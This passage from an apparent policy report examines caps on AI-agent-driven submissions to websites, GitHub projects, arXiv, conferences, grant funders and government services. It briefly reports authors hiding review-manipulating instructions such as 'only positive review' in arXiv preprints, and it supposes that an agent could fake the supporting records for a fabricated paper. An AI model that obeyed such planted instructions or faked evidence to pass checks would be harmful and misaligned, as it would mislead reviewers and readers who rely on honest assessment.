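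This limit relies on a trusted issuer, the kind of authority that Douceur showed to be necessary. An issuer that refuses or withdraws a credential can shut someone out of every site that demands one. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, but that weakens the limit. If a site accepts five issuers and each gives the same person a credential, that person can post 100 times a day instead of 20.

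Many people also lack the documents that a government issuer would probably ask for. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official identification. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises instead. It has issued credentials on a large scale since 2023, but Kenya suspended its enrolment that year and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in 2024. People don't need documents for an iris scan, but they have to trust the issuer with biometric data they can't change.

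People can also sell or rent out their credentials. ACT makes a sale safer for the buyer because, as Schlesinger and Katz note, a holder can spend zero credits to produce a fresh token for someone else, after which the old one no longer works. Tying credentials to a particular phone, or requiring a new face scan for each use, would make renting harder but also make agents less useful.

Even if people rent out their credentials, the limit makes bulk posting more expensive. At a rent of a dollar a day, a principal who wants 1,000 posts must rent 49 credentials in addition to their own, so each extra post costs five cents. Storm's campaign would have lost money at that price. An agent that earns $50 per sale could still profit if more than one post in 1,000 led to a sale. The rental market in effect turns the cap into a price, paid to people who give up their allowance.

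### PACT: many weaker checks

Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, reported in June that Cloudflare and the browser makers Mozilla, Google and Microsoft were developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a system that doesn't need proof of personhood. Mozilla argues that sites need to know only that each visitor has something an attacker can't easily copy, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an established account, and don't need to know who the visitor is.

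Any website with such a relationship could act as an "Anchor" and give its users endorsements. The user's browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential from a "Moderator", which sets the limit for one or more sites. The Moderator learns that the endorsement came from an Anchor it trusts, but not which one. It can then raise or lower the credential's allowance based on the visitor's behavior, without tracking them. Someone with no endorsement would face a CAPTCHA or a login, as now, so people without documents wouldn't be shut out completely.

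Hiding the Anchor protects privacy but weakens the limit. If a Moderator trusts both a $5 subscription and a free account that attackers can create for five cents, it cannot tell which one a newcomer used. It must therefore give every newcomer the same starting allowance, low enough to be safe even for five-cent accounts. Newcomers would have to earn a larger allowance through good behaviour, as new email domains do at Gmail. Someone with three subscriptions and two phone numbers might also collect five credentials, so PACT would make extra identities costly but would not guarantee one per person.

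An agent could carry its user's credential, which leaves the user accountable for its behaviour. When a Moderator covers many sites, one faulty agent could reduce its user's access to all of them. Alternatively, the agent's operator could act as an Anchor and vouch for its own agents. Cloudflare expects operators to vouch carefully because issuers would stop trusting an operator that handed out too many tokens. But operators also earn money from customers who want to do more, and distrusting a large operator would penalise all its honest users.

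Mozilla wants many Anchors because it fears control by device makers. Apple's Private Access Tokens require hardware that Apple controls, and Google's Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have let websites demand approved browsers and devices. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) doubts that PACT can prevent such control, because it expects attackers to farm tokens from Anchors and sites to respond by demanding proof of approved hardware.

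PACT was not yet live at the end of July, according to Manic's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (2026). In November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) was still defining the problem that servers see the intermediary and not the user behind it. Nobody has measured how well PACT limits people who run many agents.

### Identifying the agent, its principal or its operator

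Other proposals make agents more identifiable. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, linked to information about the system. This helps people trace an incident to the agent that caused it. It is the worst basis for a cap in the first table, because one principal's fifty agents would have fifty identifiers. A site could add up their posts only if each identifier also included the principal.

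*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) links agents to their users by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with Google" buttons. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records that the user has authorised the agent to do certain things for a certain time. A site can then count all fifty of a user's agents against that user, and cancel one agent's permission without affecting the others. Because the tokens identify the user to the site, they suit a bank or an employer better than a public forum where people want to be anonymous. A site also can't tell from the tokens whether two user accounts belong to the same person.

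A platform may still refuse an agent that can prove its user authorized it. Pattison and colleagues, like Bandara and colleagues, want agents to have the same access as their users. But they see a legal standard forming in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, under which an agent needs permission from both the platform and the user.

Web Bot Auth, the system of signed requests that Cloudflare supports, identifies an agent's operator. The operator publishes a public key, which websites use to check the signature on each request. Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents, has adopted the system for its customers, and Cloudflare's customers can set rules for signed traffic. But individual users now direct many bots, as Lee notes in *The age of agents*, and the operator's signature doesn't distinguish between those users. Cloudflare opposes adding users' identities to the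 signatures because of the privacy risk.

Signatures also create gatekeepers. Agent Community, a site that advocates for agents, complains that operators must apply to join Cloudflare's list of trusted agents, meet its policies and send enough traffic, and that Cloudflare removes those that become inactive. A person running one agent at home would struggle to qualify. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let sites recognise and limit wanted bots without tying a request to a particular sender, but it is only an early draft.

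### People who need more than the limit

A researcher checking thousands of public records may have a good reason to exceed any limit meant for ordinary users. Per-person limits also let organisations post according to how many staff they have, whatever their needs. If each employee brings a personal credential that allows 20 posts a day, a company with 5,000 staff can post 100,000 times a day and a charity with three staff can post 60 times.

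A site could review requests for higher limits, but that takes staff time. It could also sell extra credits, which ACT allows without creating a record of how each customer uses them. A free allowance for each account rewards people who open more accounts, but with one credential per person, a site could make the first 20 posts each day free and charge five cents for each one after that. The principal with fifty agents would then pay $49 for 1,000 posts. Rentals would limit how much the site could charge, though. If other people's allowances of 20 posts rented for less than a dollar a day, the principal would save money by renting them.

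## GitHub pull requests: caps chosen by each project

Software projects on GitHub need limits before personhood credentials are available, so they set them per account, and each project picks its own number. Many of these projects are open source, so anyone can read and reuse the code. Anyone with an account can propose a change by opening a pull request, which shows the lines the sender wants to add or delete. The project's maintainers, who have write access (permission to change the code themselves), either merge the proposal or close it.

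A coding agent can produce a pull request from a one-sentence prompt, but a reviewer has to understand the change, look for errors and security holes, and decide whether the project should have it at all. Moraes and Wolf (2026) report in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, a post on GitHub's blog, that developers now merge over 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023. Maintainers accepted all of those, and many probably came from people working on their own teams' code. The figure shows that people are producing far more code, but it doesn't measure how much unwanted code reaches volunteers.

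Senders also benefit from pull requests because GitHub displays people's contributions on their profiles, where recruiters look at them (Neil, 2026, *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*). A sender can have an agent find a project, find a fault in it and propose a fix, even if the sender has never used the software.

### Three open pull requests at DataFusion

Apache DataFusion is a query engine that developers build into database software. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled. One account opened twelve in under three hours. Some accounts had submitted more than 500 pull requests.

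Lamb, who helps maintain DataFusion, used to feel that every contributor deserved a review, because learning the codebase and preparing a change took a lot of work, which was evidence of commitment. Once a short prompt could produce the same pull request, submitting one was no longer evidence of commitment, but reviewing it took just as long.

After a community discussion, the project limited contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. The account that sent twelve would have had to choose three. Lamb considers the choice itself useful because it shows maintainers which changes the contributor cares about.

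The project made several other changes:

- Its policy now tells agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close unsupervised ones sooner.
- A script labels unusually prolific authors. Maintainers close these authors' pull requests much more readily if they don't answer review comments or paste in unedited agent output.
- Automated tests now run in each contributor's own copy of the code and use up the contributor's GitHub computing allowance. DataFusion had been running them on capacity it shares with other Apache projects, and on some days jobs waited more than seven hours to start.

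Moving the tests had the clearest effect. Waiting times fell back to minutes. It is also the closest DataFusion came to a congestion price, because each pull request's tests now use the sender's own allowance instead of delaying everyone else's tests.

The effect of the cap is harder to judge. The number of open pull requests was still climbing on 1 December, but it might have climbed faster without a cap, and the project changed several things at once. A cap per account can't limit the total when new accounts keep arriving. If each account has three pull requests open, 167 accounts are enough to keep 500 open.

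Lamb has also become stricter about what he approves. When one change ran to more than 1,200 lines, he asked its author to make it easier to check, and the project merged a version with 191. Stricter review improves the code but takes more of the reviewer's time, which no cap on open items accounts for.

### How GitHub's limit works

In June, GitHub introduced the setting that DataFusion uses. According to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026), a project's maintainers choose how many pull requests such a user can have open at once. A user who reaches the limit must close a pull request or have one merged before opening another. Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors by adding them to a bypass list, without giving them write access. Since August, an organisation has been able to set one limit for all its projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at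 the organization level*, 2026).

Pull requests that an AI agent opens count towards its user's limit, so fifty agents working through one account share three slots. This is close to the cap per principal that anonymous credentials aim for, although ten accounts still get thirty slots. Drafts don't count because maintainers can filter them out of their review list. One developer objected that drafts could become a way around the limit, and a GitHub employee replied in the public discussion that the company might reconsider.

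The limit applies to open items, so it works differently from a cap per month. If a contributor keeps $c$ slots full and each pull request stays open for an average of $W$ days, the contributor can open

$$\frac{c}{W}$$

pull requests a day. The table compares a cap of three open items with a cap of nine per 30 days.

| Average time until closed or merged | Cap of three open | Cap of nine per 30 days |
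|---|---|---|
| 6.5 hours | 332 per 30 days | 9 |
| 3 days | 30 | 9 |
| 10 days | 9 | 9 |
| 30 days | 3 | 9 |

A cap on open items allows fewer new submissions when reviewers fall behind and more when they catch up, much as a congestion price would. A monthly cap, such as arXiv's for papers, stays the same however busy the reviewers are.

The weakness of this cap is that a quick rejection frees a slot just as a merge does. If a maintainer closes bad pull requests within hours, the sender can open more, and senders can also close their own to make room. Meanwhile, a careful contributor with three good changes in a slow queue can't submit a fourth. A project that wants to limit how many pull requests its maintainers look at, and not just how many are open at once, also needs to limit how many can be opened in a given period.

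Moraes and Wolf quote maintainers who welcomed the feature. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, which makes software for building agents, said it had made the team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, said enthusiastic users had been sending many changes that needed nearly identical reviews, and that the project could now keep accepting outside work at a manageable rate. GitHub chose these quotes, published them a day after announcing the limits, and gave no figures on how queues had changed.

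Moraes and Wolf acknowledge that one project's limit doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests in hundreds of others. GitHub could count a user's pull requests across projects, which no single project can do, and it was exploring such controls in June.

On 28 October, GitHub began letting maintainers automatically exempt accounts that are above a certain age or have a certain number of merged pull requests in the project (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*). The second test is harder to cheat because a maintainer must have accepted the account's earlier work, whereas anyone can open an account and wait.

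### What maintainers flagged as slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests whose titles or labels contained terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 accounts. The monthly number stayed at five or below for most of the first year, then reached 342 in May 2026 and stayed close to that until the data ended in July.

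Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged pull requests, and two of them, Hugging Face's Transformers and a Python tool called Click, had 42% of the total. Raskin and colleagues treat their count as a minimum, because many projects reject such work without using the word "slop". Some of the rise could be due to the word becoming more popular.

Of the flagged pull requests, 97.9% were closed without being merged, half of them within about six and a half hours. Maintainers closed about 90% of these, and bots or the senders closed the rest. Projects merged only 11, and 27 were still open. Raskin and colleagues compare this with an older study of ordinary pull requests, in which projects merged about 85%. The comparison is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because maintainers attach the label to work they have already decided to reject.

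The typical flagged pull request changed only 37 lines in two files, so a limit on length would not have stopped it. A cap per account would not have stopped most of them either. At Click, 256 accounts sent the 291 flagged pull requests, so even a lifetime limit of one per account would have prevented only 35. At Transformers, 298 accounts sent 454, and the same limit would have prevented 156. Caps work against an account that sends twelve in an afternoon, but these two projects mostly faced many people sending one or two each.

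Raskin and colleagues also read the discussions and recorded why maintainers had flagged or closed each pull request. These were the most common reasons, and some pull requests had more than one.

| Maintainers' reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no other reason | 117 |
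| Change had no value | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| Sender's profile | 82 |
| Duplicate of an open pull request | 76 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 |

Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439 cases where maintainers gave no reason, so this was much less common in other projects. Maintainers may have been too tired to explain, or they may have had a policy of not replying.

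### Judging the sender instead of the code

Closing pull requests because of the sender's profile can turn away newcomers with good changes. On Transformers, an automated check flags new accounts and accounts that have copied an unusually large number of projects in a day, regardless of the code they submit. When GitHub let projects restrict pull requests to collaborators in February, one commenter called the setting "anti-OSS" and said it would keep new members out. The commenter wanted GitHub to detect pull requests from agents and let projects block only those, according to Visual Studio Magazine. Others replied that maintainers had always been free to refuse outside work.

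Detecting AI use would be fairer if it worked, but only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests disclosed it at the outset. Without disclosure, maintainers have to judge by how the text looks. They closed 117 pull requests on that ground alone, and those closures can equally be criticized as unfair.

Maintainers reply that they don't have time to review everything. Lamb explains in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) that he used to put newcomers first because DataFusion needed more people to write code. The project now receives far more code than anyone can review, and established contributors often wait weeks for his response. He plans to favour people who use the software, previous contributors, pull requests that another contributor has approved, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history.

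An invented example shows why this can be sensible even when it is unfair to individuals. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes, and maintainers merge 10% of newcomers' pull requests and 60% of those from known contributors. In five hours of reviewing, a maintainer would merge, on average, one change from newcomers or six from known contributors. But a project that never reads newcomers' work will eventually run out of reviewers, because all known contributors start as newcomers.

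Lamb admits that this is a chicken-and-egg problem but is confident that motivated people will find a way in. Nobody has measured how many do. Raskin and colleagues note that only 4.1% of senders protested when maintainers flagged or closed their work, which suggests that serious mistakes were uncommon. This is weak evidence, because a discouraged newcomer may leave without protesting.

The game engine Godot limits what newcomers can propose rather than how much. Under the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), people with three or fewer merged pull requests need permission to submit new features or major restructuring, but they can still fix bugs and improve documentation. The foundation wants to keep training future maintainers. Volunteers tolerate tedious reviewing partly because they are teaching someone, and they lose that reward when the contributor passes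 the review comments to a language model. Godot therefore also bans autonomous agents and substantial AI-written code.

Automated tests can check code without using a maintainer's time. Chiang reports that the data-transfer program curl has kept its pull requests open to everyone because no human needs to review one until it has passed all 200 automated jobs. The tests can catch broken code, but a change can pass all of them and still solve a problem nobody has. Maintainers in the study by Raskin and colleagues rejected many changes as senseless or worthless, a judgment that requires knowing the project.

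Limits based on reputation help control the volume of pull requests, but projects still have to check what trusted people submit. Chiang points out that the attackers behind the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm released malicious code through developer accounts that others already trusted.

### curl removes a reward

curl had a different problem with its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security vulnerabilities. Between April 2019 and January 2026 the programme confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, according to Chiang. More than 15% of reports had once turned out to be real, but from 2025 the share fell below 5%. curl's author, Daniel Stenberg, blamed a flood of AI slop, and ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 so that people would have no reason to invent reports for money.

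The average payment was about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability, so at a success rate of 5%, sending a report was worth about $57 on average, far more than an agent would need to spend writing one. For a sender who cares only about money, ending the bounty has the same effect as charging $57 per report, and the project doesn't have to collect payments or identify anyone.

However, it costs careful researchers more. Someone whose reports are right half the time loses an expected $575 per report. A refundable $61 bond alongside the bounty would have made reporting unprofitable at a 5% success rate, while the careful researcher would still have expected to earn about $545 per report. But curl would have had to hold strangers' deposits and settle disputes over them, and people without $61 to risk might not have reported real vulnerabilities.

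By April, Stenberg was calling AI-assisted security reports "really good", according to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article that cites Help Net Security. If so, quality recovered within three months of the bounty's end. Language models were also improving during those months, so ending the bounty may have had little to do with the recovery.

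No project can do the same for pull requests on its own, because much of the reward for a pull request is a better-looking GitHub profile, and only GitHub can change what profiles display.

### Projects closed to outside code

Some projects have in effect set the cap at zero. Since February, GitHub has let maintainers turn pull requests off or restrict them to collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of projects' AI policies, quotes PocketBase's notice that it had temporarily closed pull requests to outsiders because of spam from language models. Closing individual pull requests aggressively is still the most common countermeasure in those policies, at 48.4%.

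MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that the drawing software project tldraw and the agent framework Flue also refuse outside pull requests, and that their maintainers prefer to use their own agents. Flue automatically closes each outside pull request and turns it into a bug report or a discussion. This keeps the contributor's idea and lets the maintainers decide whether to have an agent write the code. The project loses little by discarding an outsider's code if it was only the output of a short prompt, but it loses more if someone spent a week on a difficult fix.

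Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, still gets pull requests from its community but relies increasingly on its own agents. In late June it had over 1,000 open issues (bug reports and feature requests) and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel then set up separate agents to reproduce bugs, write fixes and review the fixes. Four weeks later, it reported that this system wrote 25% to 35% of merged pull requests and closed 70% to 80% of issues. Those are the company's own figures, and closing an issue doesn't always mean solving it. Vercel engineer Lars Grammel argues that a project can learn from an agent setup's record how reliable it is, but knows little about the agents strangers use.

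A project that uses agents to test pull requests has to pay for them. AutoGPT's testing system starts eight agents and runs the whole program for a pull request. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* warns that such tools cost real money. A company like Vercel can afford them more easily than a volunteer who maintains one popular library.

Bug reports can overwhelm a project too. Since 29 June, projects have been able to let only collaborators open issues. Chiang considers this restriction more serious because issues are the main way for people who don't write code to report problems. In September, the web framework Laravel stopped accepting issues for some of its smaller packages and asked for pull requests instead, the opposite of Flue's policy. In *No more issues*, brendt_gd (2026) warns that a single widespread bug could then attract dozens of pull requests with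 the same fix, each triggering automated tests.

Flue and Laravel can make opposite choices because GitHub leaves the decision to each project. Open source licences let anyone who disagrees with either policy copy the code and maintain a separate version, but that person would then have to review other people's pull requests.

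## arXiv and research funders: the same cap for everyone

GitHub lets every project choose its own limit on pull requests, but arXiv has set one limit for everyone. arXiv is a free website where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields share preprints, papers that have not yet been through peer review. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two new papers a month.

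### How arXiv came to the cap

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv's announcement of the cap. Submissions therefore grew by about 10% a year for eight years and then by 40% a year for two. The AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years, while other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026) of the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The article also recounts how Raphael Wimmer, who studies human-computer interaction, used the AI tool Prism to write up an experiment he had never run. It took 54 seconds.

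arXiv doesn't peer-review papers, but moderators check that each one is in the right category and meets basic scholarly standards. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, puts their number at about 300, all of them volunteers. That works out at 135 papers each in September. The month's submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

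Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks.

arXiv had already tried narrower restrictions. In autumn 2025, it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, 404 Media reported, and language models had made them easy to produce. These were never an official type of arXiv paper, as The Decoder noted, but moderators had let some in at their discretion. In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Until then an academic email address had been enough.

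In May, arXiv added a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output, such as references to nonexistent papers. The Decoder reported that their new papers must first pass peer review after the ban, and that some people worry about being falsely listed as co-authors. Times Higher Education reported in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale.

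All these rules depend on something a moderator can see, such as the type of paper, a missing endorsement or an obvious blunder. An agent that writes a thin but tidy research paper for an established author breaks none of them. A cap applies without anyone judging the paper.

### What the cap counts

闻乐 summarises most of the details from arXiv's list of frequently asked questions:

- The limit is two new submissions per calendar month, with all categories counted together.
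- Rejected papers count, because moderators have spent time on them. Papers that the submitter withdraws before arXiv announces them don't count.
- A paper uses up the allowance of the person who submits it, not of the co-authors.
- Nobody can have more than three active submissions (papers still being processed) at once. This limit dates from 2024.
- The monthly limit covers only new papers. Authors can still replace a paper with a revised version, but after the fifth version arXiv accepts only one replacement a week.

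arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines and advises authors to plan ahead.

The limit of three active papers did little on its own. If processing takes two days, someone who keeps three papers in the queue can submit 45 in a month. The limit still helps at the turn of the month, when a person could otherwise submit two papers on 31 October and two more on 1 November.

The exemption for withdrawn papers may leave a loophole. If moderators question a paper, its author could withdraw it before they reject it and get the slot back, even though the moderators have already spent time on it.

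### A record month under the cap

arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, and submissions had been growing by about 3% a month on average. arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect, so September's figure can't include papers rushed in to avoid it.

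The cap had no obvious effect on the total, but one month is weak evidence. October has an extra day, submissions vary with conference deadlines, and the total might have been higher without the cap.

A cap per person may not lower the total number of papers. As few as 21,076 people could have submitted October's papers without breaking the rule. An invented example shows that the cap removes few papers when most people are already below it.

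| Papers each person wants to submit | People | Papers without the cap | Papers with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 800 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Total | 33,800 | 40,000 | 37,600 |

The cap removes 2,400 papers, or 6%. If the number of people in each row then grows by 40% a year, the total returns to 40,000 in just over two months. The cap removes nothing if each of the 800 has two co-authors with unused allowances who can submit the other three papers. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this.

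Moderators could still benefit more than the total suggests. Suppose an ordinary paper takes them four minutes, and a paper from someone who sends five takes 20 because it is more likely to need discussion. Removing 6% of the papers would then save 21% of the work. The real saving depends on how concentrated the bad papers are, and Dietterich's statement gave no figures.

The monthly total is therefore a poor test of the cap. Several other figures, compared before and after October, would reveal more.

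| Figure | If the cap works | If authors get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per author, including co-authored ones | Falls among the most prolific authors | Stays the same while more of their co-authors submit |
| Moderators' hours per month | Fall, or rise more slowly than before | Keep rising as before |
| Wait before arXiv announces a paper | Gets shorter | Stays the same or gets longer |
| Papers withdrawn before announcement | Stay rare | Become much more common |

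The share of papers that moderators reject would be harder to interpret. It should fall if authors send only their best work, but it would also fall if tired moderators became less strict.

### Objections to a uniform cap

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties how much science is on record to volunteers' free hours rather than to how much science people are doing. A researcher with AI tools and an automated lab can get from a question to a result in days, and would hit the limit first. In Avasthi's view, preprint servers are for small and unfinished results, since a negative result or a change of method can help another lab long before a polished paper would appear.

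Cutts points out that publication isn't the same as scientific progress and suggests that slowing publication might be good. A cap of two papers a month still allows each submitter 24 a year. Authors with more results can wait or combine them, and arXiv would welcome some combining, because it complains of "salami papers" that spread one study over several articles. But longer papers take more time to check, which offsets some of the time saved.

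Avasthi also asks why everyone should face a limit when Dietterich blames a small share of authors and the AI category has grown so much faster than the rest. Avasthi's examples include a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work and a student posting thesis chapters. The lab can get around the cap by having a co-author submit the third paper, but the student, working alone, needs three months to post six chapters. A paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) can also rotate submitters. The cap therefore restricts people who work alone the most, however careful they are.

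arXiv presents the cap as a stopgap. Boboris explains that there used to be an obvious practical limit to how fast someone could write papers, and moderators restrained the few people far above it. With AI tools, nobody knows what a reasonable rate is, and arXiv wants time to work that out and to improve its moderation tools. It also wants to share out moderators' work fairly. Avasthi notes that arXiv has set no criteria for lifting the cap, beyond promising to monitor it.

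The best argument for a uniform rule is probably that it is easy to apply. To single out careless authors, moderators would have to read their papers and handle their appeals, which would use up the hours arXiv is trying to save. Kang's argument for a plain ceiling gives arXiv's rule less support, because co-authors can take turns submitting, so the rule doesn't limit each person's total.

### Counting every author

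The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* closed this gap with its own cap in July 2026, after submissions rose from 45–50 a month in autumn 2023 to 119 in April 2026. JPART (2026) limits each author to three submissions a year and counts a manuscript toward the limit of every listed author. An author whose first two manuscripts are both desk-rejected (turned down by the editors without peer review) can't submit a third that year. For 2026, the journal allows one more submission and one more desk rejection. It will review the policy in June 2027.

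Five people who coauthor all their papers can submit three a year under the journal's rule and ten a month, or 120 a year, on arXiv.

The journal's method would be hard to apply to arXiv as a whole, because a physics collaboration whose 1,000 members sign every paper could submit only two a month. It also gives teams a reason not to list a colleague who has reached the limit.

Machine learning conferences also limit submissions per author, and some have stricter limits for newcomers. ICLR, one of the largest, lets each person appear on at most 20 submissions to its 2027 meeting. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before, so the limit can't reduce total submissions much. The organisers find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they didn't want to hurt junior researchers in large groups with a lower limit at short notice.

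ICLR's other limit probably matters more. Each author may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no qualified author, and about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several such papers. The new rule would therefore have affected about 8% of all submissions, and removed fewer, because each author could keep one. The conference rejected a quarter of the papers without a qualified author before review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that had one.

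This makes the right to submit depend on the supply of reviewers, so more papers should bring more people who can review them. It also gives newcomers a reason to add a qualified co-author who did none of the work. ICLR acknowledges this risk of "gift authorships" and says it is watching for them. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allows 12 submissions per author in 2027, but only three for someone who has never had a paper accepted there or at one of three other large conferences.

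Per-author caps can hurt co-authors who are well within the limit. Suppose a professor appears on 22 papers at a conference that allows 20. If the organisers reject the last two submitted, one may be a student's only paper, while several of the 20 they keep are by people with many other papers. In *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*, Cao, Li and colleagues propose choosing which papers to reject so that the harm is spread more fairly. A computer can quickly find the choice that is fairest on average, but they prove that protecting the worst-off author is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. In case studies, their system was fairer than existing methods, including the one used at the CVPR 2025 computer vision conference.

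### Fees, automated checks and publishing without moderation

The AI conference IJCAI-ECAI charged for submissions in 2026. Under its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), a paper was free if none of its authors appeared on another submission, and every other paper cost $100. Someone who wrote alone paid nothing for one paper, $200 for two and $1,000 for ten. A student's only paper cost $100 if the student's supervisor co-wrote it and was also on another submission.

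The money pays for discounts on conference registration for good reviewers, and IJCAI-ECAI carries any surplus over to later years. Unlike a cap, a fee can pay for some of the work that submissions create. But $100 may not deter many people. If the conference accepts one paper in five, the fee stops only papers whose acceptance would be worth less than $500 to their authors. It could also stop a good paper by a student without funding. The fee isn't a congestion price, since it stays the same however many papers arrive.

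Avasthi would rather have arXiv use AI to handle the volume that AI creates. Authors would attach data, code and a record of what their AI tools did, and software would check whether the statistics can be recomputed and the figures match the data. Papers with good documentation would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look.

Checks like these would catch a paper about an experiment nobody ran if its author couldn't produce convincing data. They would be less useful for a theoretical paper with no data, and an agent that fakes a paper might learn to fake the supporting records too. Some authors also try to manipulate automated readers. The Decoder reports that the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions such as "only positive review" in 17 arXiv preprints. Screening software could still save moderators time if a person reviewed the doubtful cases.

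A server could also remove the queue by publishing everything and letting readers sort it out, but readers would together spend far more time than moderators would save. Suppose a category gets 1,000 worthless papers a month. Moderators who spend four minutes on each need about 67 hours to remove them. If the papers go online instead and 5,000 subscribers each spend five seconds dismissing each title, the subscribers lose almost 7,000 hours in total.

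Separate servers could reduce this waste by letting readers choose whether to look. Price (2026) quotes SocArXiv, a social science server, as saying it is happy to turn away work that would fit better elsewhere, such as on aiXiv, which accepts papers written by language models. Cutts reports that the Center for Open Science went further and indefinitely paused submissions to its general preprint server in August 2025.

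### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, announced a cap on grant applications in July 2025, more than a year before arXiv's. Since 25 September 2025, a scientist can lead at most six applications per calendar year, including renewals, revisions and resubmissions of rejected applications. An application led by several scientists counts against each one's cap, so they can't take turns as arXiv's submitters can. The NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially written.

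As evidence, the NIH cited scientists who had submitted large numbers of applications, some possibly written with AI, including one who had sent more than 40 in a single round. The agency acknowledged that relatively few investigators averaged more than six a year. The cap could therefore remove extreme cases, such as all but six of that scientist's applications, but it couldn't reduce the total much unless heavy applicants were becoming more common.

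The case for a cap is stronger for grants than for preprints. arXiv can publish one more good paper without turning another away, but a funder with a fixed budget makes about the same number of grants however many applications it receives. If each application has a 10% chance of success, a scientist who sends six has a 47% chance of at least one grant, and one who sends twelve has a 72% chance. If everyone sends twelve, the chance per application falls to 5%. Each scientist then has about a 46% chance of a grant, slightly worse than when everyone sent six, and reviewers have twice as much to read.

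## Requests to government: limits where people have a right to file

The NIH can refuse a scientist's seventh grant application because it decides how many it will consider. Courts and public offices have less freedom to set such limits. If the law lets someone challenge a benefit decision or request a government document, officials usually have to deal with the request, however many others arrive.

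### The evidence for agentic flooding

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched 12 countries for services under strain from AI-assisted requests. A language model with web access suggested 2,288 services in 13 areas, such as benefits, courts, taxes and public consultations. Models then gathered evidence on nearly all of them, and a person reviewed the results. A service had to meet three criteria:

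1. There was a plausible way for AI to make its requests cheaper to produce.
2. Demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
3. An official body or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

The search found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them. Fifty services received more requests, 76 received longer or more complex ones, and 42 had both problems.

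These figures don't show how common flooding is, because the search covered only services that might be affected. They also don't show how much of any increase AI caused. Only 25 cases have yearly volumes, and some of those volumes began rising before ChatGPT existed. Officials can often recognise a chatbot's prose, but a form with short fields looks the same whether a person or a chatbot filled it in, so the dataset may miss many services where the only sign is a rise in the number of forms.

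Schmitz and colleagues argue that, if AI weren't involved, officials and observers in many countries would all have to be making the same mistake independently. This is reasonable, but the attributions to AI may not be fully independent, because officials read the same news about AI and a government that wants to restrict access has a motive to blame bots.

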